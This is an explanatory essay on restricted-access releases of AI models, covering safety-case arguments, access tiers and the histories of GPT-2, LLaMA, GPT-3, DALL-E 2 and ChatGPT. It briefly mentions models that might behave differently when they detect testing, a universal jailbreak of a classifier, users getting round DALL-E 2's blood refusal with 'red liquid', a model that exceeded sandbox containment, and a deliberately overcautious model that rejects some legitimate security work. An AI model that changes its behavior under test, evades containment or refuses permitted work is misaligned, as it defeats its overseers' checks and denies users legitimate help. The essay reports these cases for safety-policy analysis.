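# Restricted-access deployment of AI models when safety evidence is insufficient

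## What restricted access is and what gap it fills

Restricted access means making an AI model usable only by people or organizations that its developer or a government has selected. These can be academic researchers, security companies, verified professionals, government agencies, or only the developer's own staff. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) reports that language models were mostly open until 2019, when OpenAI released GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months, and that closed or limited releases became more common after that. The best-known recent example is Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic released in 2026 only to defenders of critical software. The usual reason for restricting access is that the model might help someone do serious harm and the developer cannot yet show that it won't.

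### How a developer argues that a model is safe

The standard way to show that a model is safe is a safety case, which AI developers borrowed from industries such as nuclear power and aviation. It has a claim (what is safe, for whom, under what conditions), evidence (such as test results or expert reviews), and an argument for why the evidence supports the claim. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Google DeepMind, 2025) takes its definition from a British Ministry of Defence standard, under which the case must show that a system is "safe for a given application in a given environment". This matters for restricted access because a developer only has to argue that a model is safe for a particular use and setting, not that it is safe in general.

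In *Safety Cases*, Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) sorted possible safety arguments into four kinds, which they illustrated with reasons to believe a robber won't steal a diamond: the robber is an infant (inability), is in jail (control), or doesn't steal (trustworthiness), or the head of the security service vouches for the diamond's safety (deference). For AI, deference means relying on the word of credible AI advisers. They expected developers to rely on these arguments in that order as models improve. Anthropic and Google DeepMind both refer to the scheme in their safety frameworks, as *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) notes.

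An inability argument holds that the model lacks the skill to cause a given harm, even with every restriction removed. Nobody can test this directly, because that would mean having the model build a weapon. Instead, a red team, a group that thinks like attackers, lists the ways someone could use the model for harm and designs safe proxy tasks that any such plan would depend on. The developer then fine-tunes the model on those tasks, giving it extra training on worked examples, to bring out skills that plain questioning might miss. If the model still fails, it can't do the harm, provided that fine-tuning brings out hidden skills, the red team hasn't overlooked a much better plan, and nothing improves the model after release.

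One of Clymer and colleagues' illustrative proxy tasks is a set of questions about bioweapon development with a pass mark of 50 percent. Suppose, using invented scores, that last year's model scored 30 percent after fine-tuning and the developer released it to everyone because of that result, but this year's model scores 70 percent. Nobody has shown that the new model can help build a weapon, since answering basic questions is a long way from that. The red team designed the test so that a failure would rule out danger, and a pass is much less informative. But the developer can no longer argue that the model is safe because it fails the test. In situations like this, according to OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, the company has treated a model as over a danger threshold simply because it could not rule that out.

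The developer could now argue from safeguards instead, using trained refusals and classifiers that screen requests and block the dangerous ones. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) outlines such an argument, which claims that the model and its safeguards together do not raise the risk of a large-scale harm above some threshold. Part of the support is that the developer would notice problems and fix them in time, with the reaction time set at one month, a figure the paper acknowledges is arbitrary. In the bioweapon example, however, the classifier is new, and testers have just found a universal jailbreak, a trick that gets past it on a wide range of requests. The developer has therefore lost the inability argument and has no adequate safeguards argument to replace it.

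Restricted access fills this gap by narrowing the claim that the developer has to support. A developer that can't show a model is safe for anyone with an internet connection may already have enough evidence to show that it is safe for forty vetted vaccine laboratories. The developer still has to show that the laboratories are what they say they are and that they protect their passwords. Clymer and colleagues give compliance with the terms of service as another example of an assumption that a developer has to justify. These assumptions are much easier to establish than the claim that a classifier will hold up against every attacker in the world.

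Developers now face this problem in practice. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, dated September 1, 2026, places a model at the company's "Critical" level of cybersecurity capability for the first time. With the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. A developer with a finding like this cannot argue that its model is safe on the grounds that it is unable to hack.

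Clymer and colleagues expected this. They rated inability arguments as strong evidence but weak on scalability, because a system able to automate half of all cognitive work would probably have some dangerous skills. Later work has been more critical. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) sketched an inability case for a widely available system of the time, but warned that such a case might not be sound even for near-term systems. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) worked through an example and found several open objections to the example's inability branch. For instance, a model might recognize that it is being tested and change its behavior, or become stealthier with tools and memory that the tested version lacked. The paper finds a strong case for removing that branch.

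The replacement, safety cases, is also unfinished. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) called for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement-learning run continues, and described full safety cases as an "aspirational north star".

### The access tiers

The main theoretical account of how to let people use a model without giving them a copy is *Structured Access*, a book chapter by Toby Shevlane of the University of Oxford (Shevlane, 2022). Shevlane observes that a trained model is both a file that people can copy and a tool that people can use. Anyone who has the file can use the model however they like. His example is DialoGPT, a Microsoft chatbot that often produced offensive text. Its developers published the model without the last piece of code needed to get text out of it, so users couldn't generate any text unless they found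 substitute code online, which gave them unrestricted use of the model.

Structured access means letting people use a model without giving them the model file, normally by running it on the developer's own servers. The developer can then set use controls, which govern who may do what with the model. Modification and reproduction controls stop users from getting around those rules by retraining the model or building a copy.

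Solaiman's gradient of release has six levels: fully closed, staged, hosted behind a simple interface, reachable through a programming interface (an API), downloadable, and fully open, training data included. Toward the open end, outsiders can audit and study a system more easily, and the developer has less control over what they do with it. (Staged release is an odd member of this list, since it is a path through the other levels.) The gradient mostly describes how a model reaches people. Which people it reaches is a further choice, which Solaiman calls gating. Ordered by that choice, the access tiers are:

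| Access tier | Who can use the model | What the developer can observe | Can the developer revoke access? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff only | The developer's employees and internal systems | Whatever it decides to log | Yes, immediately |
| Government only | Selected agencies | Requests and answers if the developer hosts the model; little or nothing if the agency runs it | Yes if hosted; otherwise only by agreement |
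| Named partners | Organizations that the developer picks | Requests and answers for each organization, but not what the partner does with them | Yes, one organization at a time |
| Verified applicants | Anyone who applies and proves who they are and what they do | Requests and answers, tied to a known person or employer | Yes, and a banned user will struggle to return |
| Waitlist | Anyone who signs up, once the developer lets them in | Requests and answers, tied to an account whose owner may be a stranger | Yes, though the user can try again under another name |
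| Public with safeguards | Anyone in a supported country | The same, at a volume that needs automated monitoring | Yes for an account, less reliably for a person |
| Open weights | Anyone with suitable hardware | Perhaps downloads; nothing about use on private machines | No |

The last two columns depend mostly on who holds the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. A developer that sends the weights to twenty trusted laboratories has formally limited access to named partners, but the result is close to open weights because any of the twenty can pass the file on. Solaiman considers gated downloads unreliable for this reason. Weights can also leak when a developer plans to host a model first and publish the weights later, as happened with the image generator Stable Diffusion in 2022, 12 days after its hosted release. Hosted access has smaller weaknesses, such as shared passwords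 and shared screens.

In the top row, "whatever it decides to log" is literal, because each developer decides how closely to monitor its own staff's use. Clymer and colleagues nonetheless count internal use as a deployment that needs its own safety argument, though laws and company frameworks define deployment differently. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* reported in November 2026 that OpenAI now monitors all internal uses that involve tools, after a July incident showed that isolated computing environments alone could not contain its most capable models. Governments also want early access. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, describes plans in a US executive order for a voluntary preview of certain models, given to the US government alone before any "trusted partner" gets access.

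At the bottom of the table, release is irreversible and the safeguards are relatively easy to remove, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026). But "anyone" overstates how many people can use such a model. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025), the successor to the gradient paper, separates availability from access, and divides access into resourcing, technical usability and utility. It estimates that the graphics processors needed to run Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 405B locally cost $200,000 or more, which excludes most hobbyists but is unlikely to exclude a government or a well-funded criminal group. A good chat interface, meanwhile, can make a closed model useful to attackers with few computer skills. A tier's name is therefore only a rough guide to how many people could do damage with the model.

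Other additions since 2023 mostly concern who belongs in which tier. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025) focuses on cyber defenders and offers developers three approaches: promote access, manage it, or deny it by default. Charnock, Tlaie and O'Brien (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, focus on outside evaluators, who often get too little access and time to test a model properly. The lowest of their three levels is black-box access with minimal information, and the highest is white-box access, which includes the model's internals, with comprehensive information. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) would require identity checks, logging and revocation for the most capable systems, so that every use can be traced to an accountable party. It also sets a ceiling above which nobody should build or deploy a system, whatever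 the access rules.

One objection to restricted access is that it lets private companies decide who gets powerful tools. Shevlane replies that governments or independent bodies could set the access rules, and that open release spreads power less than people assume, because users can use the technology themselves but have no say over how others use it. The second reply is good, but the first looks weaker as long as companies do most of the choosing. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026), for example, describes organizations spending two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview.

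### Restricting a model or restricting a skill

A developer can limit who may use a model at all (a model-level restriction), or make the model public and limit who may use some of its capabilities (a capability-level restriction). In June 2026 Anthropic was doing both. It had opened Mythos Preview to more than 200 companies and governments, Axios reported. It was also releasing Fable 5, a model of the same class, to everyone, with protections that pass some high-risk cybersecurity and biology requests to another model, Claude Opus 4.8. OpenAI had made a version of GPT-5.5 with fewer guardrails for security researchers it had vetted.

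Model-level and capability-level restrictions fail in different ways. A model-level restriction fails when a selected user is careless or malicious, or when someone steals a login. It also denies everyone else the model's harmless uses. A capability-level restriction preserves most of those uses, but it works only if software can tell a dangerous request from an ordinary one, and the developer in the bioweapon example couldn't vouch for that safeguard. The software can also block harmless requests. Anthropic's Dianne Penn told Axios that the company was being deliberately conservative at launch and that Fable 5 might reject some legitimate security work.

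### What restriction is supposed to achieve

The simplest purpose of restricted access is to reduce the number of people who can use a model to do harm. Solaiman and colleagues observe that the number of potential malicious users grows with a model's reach. A smaller group of users should therefore contain fewer of them. How much this helps depends on whether the restriction excludes the dangerous users and whether they can get the same help elsewhere.

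Restriction can also give others time to prepare. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes a "defender's window", a brief period in which defenders can use advanced AI to fix weaknesses before attackers have equally good tools. *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026) estimates how long this window should last. It models the choice as a game in which the developer moves first, calibrated on the step from Claude Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview. In this model, the developer does best by giving defenders about 168 days of exclusive access, which lowers the frequency of attacks from 0.34 under immediate public release to 0.27. The gain is modest and the exact length depends on assumptions such as the cost of delay, but some period of early access was the best choice in 80 to 95 percent of the runs with varied assumptions. In practice, the window also depends on the replication lag, the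 time until a comparable capability is available from another source, which the developer doesn't control.

The remaining purpose is to gather evidence for a later decision. Solaiman describes the time between release stages as a chance to monitor malicious use and study harms, and warns that substantial research takes weeks, months or sometimes years. Clymer and colleagues point out that the public may put far more collective effort into finding jailbreaks than any group of evaluators does, so a trial that turns up few problems among selected users may be weak evidence of what will happen after a public release.

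These purposes can conflict. Limiting a model to the developer's own staff exposes it to the fewest people, so the developer learns the least about how outsiders would use it, and outside defenders get no help from it unless the developer shares what it finds. Each case from GPT-2 onward therefore needs to be judged separately on three counts: how many capable people the restriction kept from doing harm, what others accomplished with the extra time, and what the developer learned.

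## GPT-2 and LLaMA: language models given to researchers first

Selected researchers got access to OpenAI's GPT-2 (2019) and Meta's LLaMA (2023) before the public did. Neither restriction lasted as long as its developer intended. Both models look very weak by 2026 standards. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) found that an open model running on a laptop can interpret the weights of another neural network.

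### GPT-2's nine-month release

On February 14, 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model trained on 8 million web pages to predict the next word of a text. Given a sentence or two, it could continue for several coherent paragraphs, which earlier models did badly. But it sometimes wrote about fires burning under water, and only about half its samples were reasonable even on familiar topics such as Brexit.

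In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI worried that GPT-2 could be used to write misleading news articles, impersonate people, and mass-produce abusive posts, spam and phishing messages. It therefore published a paper and a much smaller version of the model, but withheld the full model's weights, training code and dataset.

OpenAI acknowledged in the announcement that some researchers could reproduce the model and publish it themselves. It hoped only to limit how many organizations could do so at first, and to give the field time to discuss the consequences. It called the decision an experiment, admitted that it might be wrong, and promised to discuss it again in six months.

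In February OpenAI declined to release the full model. According to MIT Technology Review, it changed its position in May and began a staged release, publishing larger and larger versions. The table gives the number of parameters (weights) in each of the four versions and how credible readers later found its text.

| Parameters | Share of full size | Public release | Credibility score out of 10 |
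|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million | 8% | February 14, 2019 | Not reported |
| 355 million | 23% | May 2019 | 6.07 |
| 774 million | 50% | August 20, 2019 | 6.72 |
| 1.5 billion | 100% | November 5, 2019 | 6.91 |

OpenAI also shared the larger versions of GPT-2 with four research partners. Cornell University studied whether the model's text deceived readers, and a terrorism research center at the Middlebury Institute studied how extremists could use the model. The University of Oregon tested the model for bias, and the University of Texas at Austin tested how well software could detect its output. Each partner received the model itself, a secure interface for generating text, or both.

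*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), OpenAI's report on the release, summarizes the strict terms of the partnership agreements. A partner could not use the model commercially or pass it to anyone else. It had to report on its research every four weeks and send OpenAI any manuscript 30 days before submitting it for publication. OpenAI could block publication, but only on safety grounds. The partner's liability was unlimited, while OpenAI's was tightly limited. Each agreement took extensive negotiation, and OpenAI concluded that no standard contract would suit everyone.

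This arrangement gave OpenAI considerable power over the people assessing its model. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposed a neutral "staged release board" to choose who gets early access, partly because outside auditors might otherwise fear losing access if they shared unflattering results.

### What OpenAI and its partners measured

Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain ran the Cornell experiments. In the first, a person picked the best of GPT-2's attempts at a news story. OpenAI reported in August that 72 percent of one group of readers judged the chosen stories credible, compared with 83 percent for real *New York Times* articles. But a propagandist who wants thousands of articles won't select each one by hand. For the follow-up, Kreps and McCain replaced the human selector with a script that screened out obvious failures. They also combined readers' ratings of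 clarity, accuracy and believability into one credibility score.

In the table, credibility rose by 0.65 points from the 355-million-parameter version of GPT-2 to the 774-million-parameter version, but by only 0.19 from there to the full model. Accuracy ratings varied more with model size than the other two ratings did, but accuracy mattered less than believability because readers who spotted an error often explained it away.

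OpenAI cited the small increase over the 774-million-parameter version as a reason to release the full model. The argument is reasonable, but it depends on that version already being public. Each stage of a staged release raises the baseline for the next, so a developer can reach the full model without any single step looking large. Comparing the full model with no release at all would have been a harder test.

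In the best-known detection result, an OpenAI classifier correctly sorted human text from the full GPT-2 model's text about 95 percent of the time, in a test with 5,000 samples of each. Even a 5 percent error rate would produce many false accusations, because people wrote most of the text online in 2019. Suppose a website receives 10,000 posts, of which GPT-2 wrote 100, and the classifier is wrong 5 percent of the time on both kinds. It would catch 95 of GPT-2's posts but also flag 495 human ones, so about five out of six accusations would be false. With 99.9 percent accuracy, it would wrongly flag only about 10. OpenAI estimated that a deployed detector would need between 99.9 and 99.99 percent accuracy, and said that platforms should combine detection with human judgment and metadata, such as how many accounts share an internet address.

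Detection also gets harder when someone adapts the model. In one of OpenAI's earlier tests, fine-tuning GPT-2 on Amazon reviews reduced a detector's accuracy to 76 percent. The Middlebury researchers fine-tuned GPT-2 on four sets of extremist writing (white supremacist, Marxist, jihadist and anarchist) and found that the resulting models could produce consistent propaganda for each ideology. This was the most worrying result of the partnerships, but it did not show that anyone was misusing the model this way.

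OpenAI looked for misuse by monitoring websites and forums with a history of spreading disinformation or organizing hate movements. It found people discussing how to misuse GPT-2, mostly after the press coverage in February. They showed little technical understanding, and the discussion had declined by mid-May. By November OpenAI had seen some discussion of spam and phishing but no code or working attacks, and it reported "no strong evidence of misuse".

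That finding has two limits. Solaiman and colleagues acknowledge that forum monitoring reveals little about governments or sophisticated criminals, who don't plan in public. Solaiman's team knew of several governments that had experimented with GPT-2. OpenAI also had not yet released the full model, so its months of monitoring mostly covered people who had only the smaller versions.

### The $50,000 replication

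In August 2019, while OpenAI was still withholding the full GPT-2 model, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two master's students at Brown University, published a model of the same size. They had no previous experience in language modeling. They adapted the code of Grover, a similar model from the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI, and rebuilt OpenAI's unpublished dataset by collecting web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. Their paper, *OpenGPT-2*, puts the cost at about $50,000 of cloud computing, which Google provided. The model closely matched GPT-2 on most of the standard language tests they ran, and anyone could download it.

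They made two arguments for publishing. The first was that OpenAI's strategy relied on the model being difficult to copy, which it wasn't. The second was that defenders needed a large language model because such models are the best tool for detecting text that large language models generate. The first argument is strong, but the second is weaker because OpenAI found a few months later that detectors built on RoBERTa, which isn't designed to generate text, consistently outperformed detectors of the same size built on GPT-2.

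Others besides Gokaslan and Cohen could replicate GPT-2. By August 20, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had done so, and none had yet released a full-size version. Connor Leahy, a student at the Technical University of Munich, had announced that he would publish his replica but changed his mind after talking with researchers. The restriction held for six months partly because other people chose to cooperate with it, until one group decided not to.

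After that, the case for waiting was much weaker. OpenAI still held the full model back until November 5, although other developers had released larger ones by then. It said it wanted to give the field a test case of a complete staged release. That may have been worth doing, but for the last two months of the delay, people could already download a similar model elsewhere.

### Needless alarm or a useful rehearsal

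Many researchers thought from the start that OpenAI was overreacting. *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (Howard, 2019) described the response from academic language researchers as largely negative. Critics said that the model was nothing special and didn't deserve press coverage, and they accused OpenAI of withholding it to attract attention. Packt Hub collected reactions, including one from the machine-learning researcher Anima Anandkumar, who called the decision the "opposite of open" and said that it obstructed reproducible science. The Gradient published *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model*.

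The Gradient also published a defense, *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model*, which argued that fake media had never been so easy to produce and that AI research could progress sustainably only if developers considered how people might misuse what they released.

OpenAI later moved toward the critics' view. Its *How we think about safety and alignment* presents GPT-2 as a product of the company's old belief that advanced AI would arrive in one sudden jump, which led it to treat weak systems with "outsized caution relative to their apparent power". Miles Brundage, who had worked on the release and later led policy research at OpenAI, accused the company of rewriting history (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history*). He thought the release was gradual and cautious for reasons unrelated to sudden jumps. He conceded that,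 in hindsight, releasing everything at once would probably have been fine, but said nobody knew that in February 2019.

Jack Clark, another member of the GPT-2 team and later a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a more self-critical account in 2024. *GPT-2 five years later* (Willison, 2024) summarizes his view as being that the team may have been right about what would eventually happen, but that predicting when is much harder. By 2024, training a GPT-2-class model cost around $20.

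The restriction on GPT-2 gave little protection. OpenAI found no serious misuse to prevent, and capable groups could build the model themselves. Solaiman and colleagues expected the staged release to affect mainly attackers with low or moderate skill, who were also the least able to do anything ambitious with the model.

GPT-2's restricted release was valuable mainly as a rehearsal. It produced a reusable contract, public data for detection research, and experiments on how readers respond to machine-written news. It was also low-risk, because a mistake with GPT-2 would have been survivable. In *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, Zvi warns against dismissing the decision as silly without working out exactly why it was a mistake. One plausible reason is that OpenAI had identified a real type of harm but had little evidence that GPT-2 was good enough to cause much of it.

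### LLaMA: one week from application form to torrent

Meta's situation in 2023 was different because other companies already offered stronger models through hosted services. Meta's *Introducing LLaMA*, published on February 24, argued that academics could not study such models properly without full access. LLaMA came in four sizes, from 7 to 65 billion parameters. The paper *LLaMA* reported that the 13-billion version beat OpenAI's GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters, on most tests. Its small size made it cheap to run and adapt, both for university laboratories and for anyone else who obtained the file.

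Academic researchers and people affiliated with government, civil society and industry research laboratories could apply for access to LLaMA. Meta judged applications case by case and offered a noncommercial license for research. Meta's announcement did not explain what applicants had to prove. Approved applicants downloaded the weights.

On Friday, March 3, a week after the announcement, someone posted a link on the message board 4chan that let anyone download LLaMA. CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online* reported that a user had asked Meta to add the link to its own code page. Vice's *Facebook's Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* called the posting the first leak of a major technology company's proprietary AI model. Meta sent at least one copyright takedown notice, and the targeted page went offline. But users were sharing the file by torrent,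 copying pieces from one another, so there was no central copy to remove. Meta said that some people had tried to circumvent the approval process, and defended its strategy as a balance between responsibility and openness.

Chris Meserole of the Brookings Institution told CyberScoop that LLaMA was now "in the worst place of all". Most of the public still couldn't easily use it, but any malicious actor who looked for it could. When a restricted model leaks, the license still keeps out people who obey it but doesn't stop the people the developer most wanted to exclude.

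By March 11, Willison (2023) had the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaMA running on a laptop with llama.cpp, a free program by Georgi Gerganov. The program stored each weight in only 4 bits, which reduced precision but shrank the model to a 4-gigabyte file. *Stanford Alpaca, and the acceleration of on-device large language model development* records that over the next three days, other programmers got the model running on a Raspberry Pi (a tiny, cheap computer) and on a phone, and released an installer that needed only a one-line command.

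On March 13 a Stanford group announced Alpaca, a version of LLaMA that followed instructions instead of just continuing text. Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues (2023), in *Alpaca*, started with 175 examples written by people and used an OpenAI model, text-davinci-003, to generate 52,000 more for less than $500. Fine-tuning the smallest LLaMA on these examples took three hours and cost less than $100. In a blind comparison by the five student authors, Alpaca's answers won 90 times and the OpenAI model's won 89. The test was small and its judges had worked on Alpaca. The group acknowledged the test's limits but was surprised that a model made for under $600 did about as well as OpenAI's.

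Models derived from LLaMA improved quickly. Willison reproduces a chart in which GPT-4 scored the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA at 68 percent of ChatGPT's quality, a version of Alpaca two weeks later at 76 percent, and Vicuna, another derivative, a week after that at 92 percent. The chart comes from a leaked memo, published by SemiAnalysis, in which a Google researcher warned that people would not pay for a restricted model when free, unrestricted ones were about as good.

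It is hard to say how much of this depended on the leak. The Stanford group was the kind of applicant Meta wanted, and it asked Meta for guidance before publishing any weights. The leak mattered more for the hobbyists, who did not clearly qualify for access under Meta's rules.

### The senators' letter and Llama 2

On June 6, 2023, US Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley told Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, in a letter that the company should have known LLaMA would spread, given the "seemingly minimal protections" around it. They asked how many researchers Meta had approved, how it had vetted them, and whether it had considered a hosted service or a restricted environment on its own machines. They also complained that LLaMA would do almost anything it was asked. It wrote a note from someone pretending to be a person's son in need of money, a request ChatGPT refused.

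The senators' criticism of the release process was stronger than their evidence of harm. They cited one specific use of LLaMA, in which people generated profiles and automated conversations on the dating app Tinder. They wrote that misuse for fraud and cybercrime was "easy to imagine". They also acknowledged that open models benefit research and competition, but experts told VentureBeat that their letter threatened open-source AI. Meta reaffirmed its commitment to an open approach.

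On July 18, less than five months after announcing the first LLaMA, Meta released Llama 2 with weights that both researchers and businesses could use for free. Meta (2023) said it had received more than 100,000 requests for access to the first model. It now argued that openness was safer because a large community could find and fix problems quickly. This time Meta had internal and external testers attack the chat versions before release, and it published an acceptable use policy, but it no longer tried to choose who could have the model. Meta did not attribute the change to the leak in its announcement, and it had commercial reasons to want developers building on its technology. After the leak, however, a second round of applications could have protected little.

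### Why a developer can only revoke hosted access

GPT-2's restriction ended because other people built an equivalent model, and LLaMA's ended because someone leaked the weights. Better vetting of recipients might have prevented the leak, but it would not have stopped the replication. Vetting also quickly becomes less useful as the number of recipients grows, a tradeoff that Solaiman and colleagues pointed out in 2019.

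If each recipient independently had a 1 in 1,000 chance of leaking the weights, through malice or a hacked computer, the chance of at least one leak among n recipients would be 1 − 0.999ⁿ. That is 0.4 percent for OpenAI's four partners, 63 percent for 1,000 approved researchers, and over 99 percent for 5,000. The 1-in-1,000 figure is invented, but any scheme that sends weights to thousands of people needs each of them to be extremely reliable to prevent a leak.

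A contract does not give a developer control over every copy of a model it has shared. OpenAI's GPT-2 partnership agreement let either side end the partnership with 30 days' notice, but ending it would not delete the partner's copy of the model, and someone who downloaded a leaked copy would not have signed the agreement.

Alpaca shows the difference between hosting a model and releasing the code to make it. The Stanford group offered a public demo on its own servers, with a content filter and a hidden statistical watermark in the text. On March 21 it shut the demo down, citing costs and an inadequate filter. The code stayed available, as The Stanford Daily's *How Stanford researchers attempted to make a new ChatGPT* (2023) noted, so anyone with LLaMA's weights could make their own Alpaca without the filter or the watermark.

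Developers who host their models still have this option in 2026. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company paused its staff's access to a model trained for long tasks after the model behaved unexpectedly, built new tests and monitoring, and then restored limited access. Unauthorized users can still get into hosted models, as they did with Claude Mythos Preview, but the developer can shut them out again.

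Keeping a model's weights private doesn't stop people from copying its skills through a hosted service. OpenAI never released the weights of text-davinci-003, and its terms prohibited using the model to develop competitors. A Stanford group still transferred much of the model's ability to follow instructions into LLaMA by training it on 52,000 examples that the group had paid to generate with text-davinci-003. The group cited OpenAI's terms when it limited the resulting model, Alpaca, to academic research. OpenAI could have closed the group's account afterwards, but the examples were already public.

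## GPT-3, DALL-E 2 and ChatGPT: waitlists and previews that became products

After GPT-2, OpenAI kept its main models on its own servers. The language model GPT-3 had a waitlist for 17 months, and DALL-E 2, which makes images from written descriptions, had one for less than six. The chatbot ChatGPT was open to anyone from its first day. OpenAI mostly explained the waitlists as safety measures. They partly were, but OpenAI was also short of computing capacity and testing products it hoped to sell.

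### GPT-3: 17 months of private beta

On June 11, 2020, OpenAI began a private beta of its API, which let approved programmers send text to GPT-3 and receive a continuation. OpenAI (2020) said it would start small because it couldn't anticipate every consequence of the technology. Hosting the model would also bring in revenue, spare customers the expense of running it, and let OpenAI cut off anyone who misused it. At first OpenAI offered the beta free for two months, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI to sell its headline-grabbing text generator as an API* (2020).

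OpenAI's main safeguard for GPT-3 was to review the products customers built on it before they could launch. It asked how risky each product was, who would use it, and what the customer would do about misuse. OpenAI was wary of products that let people generate large amounts of text from any prompt, and more comfortable if a person checked the output or a filter screened it.

OpenAI had received tens of thousands of requests for access to GPT-3 by September 2020, when it licensed the model to Microsoft (OpenAI, 2020). *GPT‑3 powers the next generation of apps* (OpenAI, 2021) reported that by March 2021 more than 300 products and tens of thousands of developers were using GPT-3, which was generating 4.5 billion words a day. People could read only a small fraction of that output. The waitlist remained in place for another eight months.

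OpenAI dropped the GPT-3 waitlist on November 18, 2021. OpenAI (2021) credited "progress with safeguards", including models that followed instructions better, a free content filter, and monitoring for misuse. Developers in supported countries could now experiment immediately, but OpenAI still reviewed their products before launch. The waitlist had therefore mattered most as a barrier to people who could misuse the model without launching a product, such as a spammer copying text from a test account.

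OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also had a commercial reason to want more users. He said in Microsoft's *New Azure OpenAI Service combines access to powerful GPT-3 language models* that OpenAI had long wanted to scale GPT-3 "as broadly as possible".

Four months after the opening, OpenAI reported in *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) that it had stopped hundreds of people or groups trying to misuse GPT-3. It had prepared mainly for political disinformation, but also found spam for dubious medical products and people role-playing racist fantasies. It had limited the length of GPT-3's output because earlier propagandists had written long articles by hand. The limit was a reasonable precaution, but it took a trial of longer outputs with a few customers for OpenAI to learn that it had made little difference to rule-breaking. The company came to suspect that short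 posts promoting misleading content were the bigger danger.

### DALL-E 2: from 400 people to anyone

OpenAI opened DALL-E 2 in more steps, and reported more figures along the way.

| Date in 2022 | Who could use DALL-E 2 | Reported use |
|---|---|---|
| April | Up to 400 selected people | Not reported |
| May 18 | Up to 1,000 more people a week from the waitlist | 3 million images so far |
| July 20 | 1 million people invited over the following weeks, with paid credits | Not reported |
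| September 28 | Anyone who signed up | 1.5 million users, 2 million images a day |
| November 3 | Developers too, through an API | 3 million users, 4 million images a day |

OpenAI first capped access to DALL-E 2 at 400 users so that people could review the images and study potential misuse, according to Analytics India Magazine's *Why is OpenAI slow in releasing its innovation to public*. The group included 200 OpenAI employees, 165 "company friends" (among them board members, some Microsoft staff, and employees' friends and relatives), ten creative professionals and a few researchers. OpenAI could learn from them what DALL-E 2 was capable of, but not much about what a determined abuser would try.

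In May, *DALL·E 2 research preview update* (Jang, 2022) reported that OpenAI had flagged fewer than 0.05 percent of the images that users downloaded or shared publicly. Human reviewers confirmed about 30 percent of those flags as violations, or at most about one image in 6,700. OpenAI had also asked users not to share realistic images that included faces. Jang wrote that OpenAI would add users faster as it learned more and gained confidence in its safety system.

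Nine weeks later, OpenAI invited a million people, which would have taken 19 years at the earlier rate of 1,000 a week. *DALL·E now available in beta* (2022) lists the changes OpenAI had made in the meantime. DALL-E 2 now rejected uploaded photos with realistic faces and requests for the likeness of public figures, and OpenAI had added techniques to stop it from producing realistic faces of real people. OpenAI had thus replaced some of its reliance on trusted users' good behavior with software safeguards before it widened access, which is how a staged release should work.

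The preview also exposed a side effect of one safeguard. Joanne Jang, DALL-E's product manager, told NPR that removing sexual images from the training data had sharply reduced how often women appeared in DALL-E 2's pictures. OpenAI adjusted the system, and its *Reducing bias and improving safety in DALL·E 2* reported that users were then 12 times as likely to say that the images included people of diverse backgrounds. DALL-E 2 also refused to draw blood, but users could get much the same picture by asking for "red liquid", according to *Surreal or too real?* (2022), an NPR story carried by Michigan Public.

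Computing capacity was a separate reason for the waitlist. According to Michigan Public, OpenAI feared that its servers would "melt down" if too many people used DALL-E 2 at once, and it limited preview users to 50 images a day to reduce the strain. From July, users got 15 free credits a month after an initial 50, and could buy 115 more for $15. Charging for heavy use presumably eased the capacity problem by limiting demand and helping to pay for servers, but it did not address disinformation.

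### Stable Diffusion arrives first

On August 22, 2022, Stability AI published the weights of Stable Diffusion, an image generator that ran on a good home graphics card. OpenAI was still working through its waitlist for DALL-E 2. People it had kept waiting or banned could now make images on their own computers, where nobody could enforce a content policy.

OpenAI opened DALL-E 2 to everyone five weeks later. It said in *DALL·E now available without waitlist* (2022) that lessons from real use had improved its safety systems and made wider access possible. It cited stronger filters and new ways to detect misuse, and didn't mention competitors. Some users thought OpenAI had waited too long. A commenter quoted in Tsai's *DALL-E Now Available Without Waitlist* (2022) found it amazing how DALL-E had "missed the boat" after starting with no equal.

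The timing suggests, but doesn't prove, that Stable Diffusion hurried OpenAI. OpenAI had invited its million users a month before Stable Diffusion came out, and that spring The Decoder's *OpenAI's DALL-E 2 is pretty compliant* had predicted a larger rollout in the summer. Stable Diffusion more clearly made the waitlist less effective, because a person who wanted images that OpenAI prohibited would probably have preferred it to DALL-E 2, even though it was rougher in some respects.

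### ChatGPT: a preview for everyone

OpenAI also called ChatGPT a "research preview" when it launched on November 30, 2022. The company had used the same term for DALL-E 2 when only 400 people could try it, but anyone with an OpenAI account could use ChatGPT for free. For ChatGPT, the term referred only to how finished the product was.

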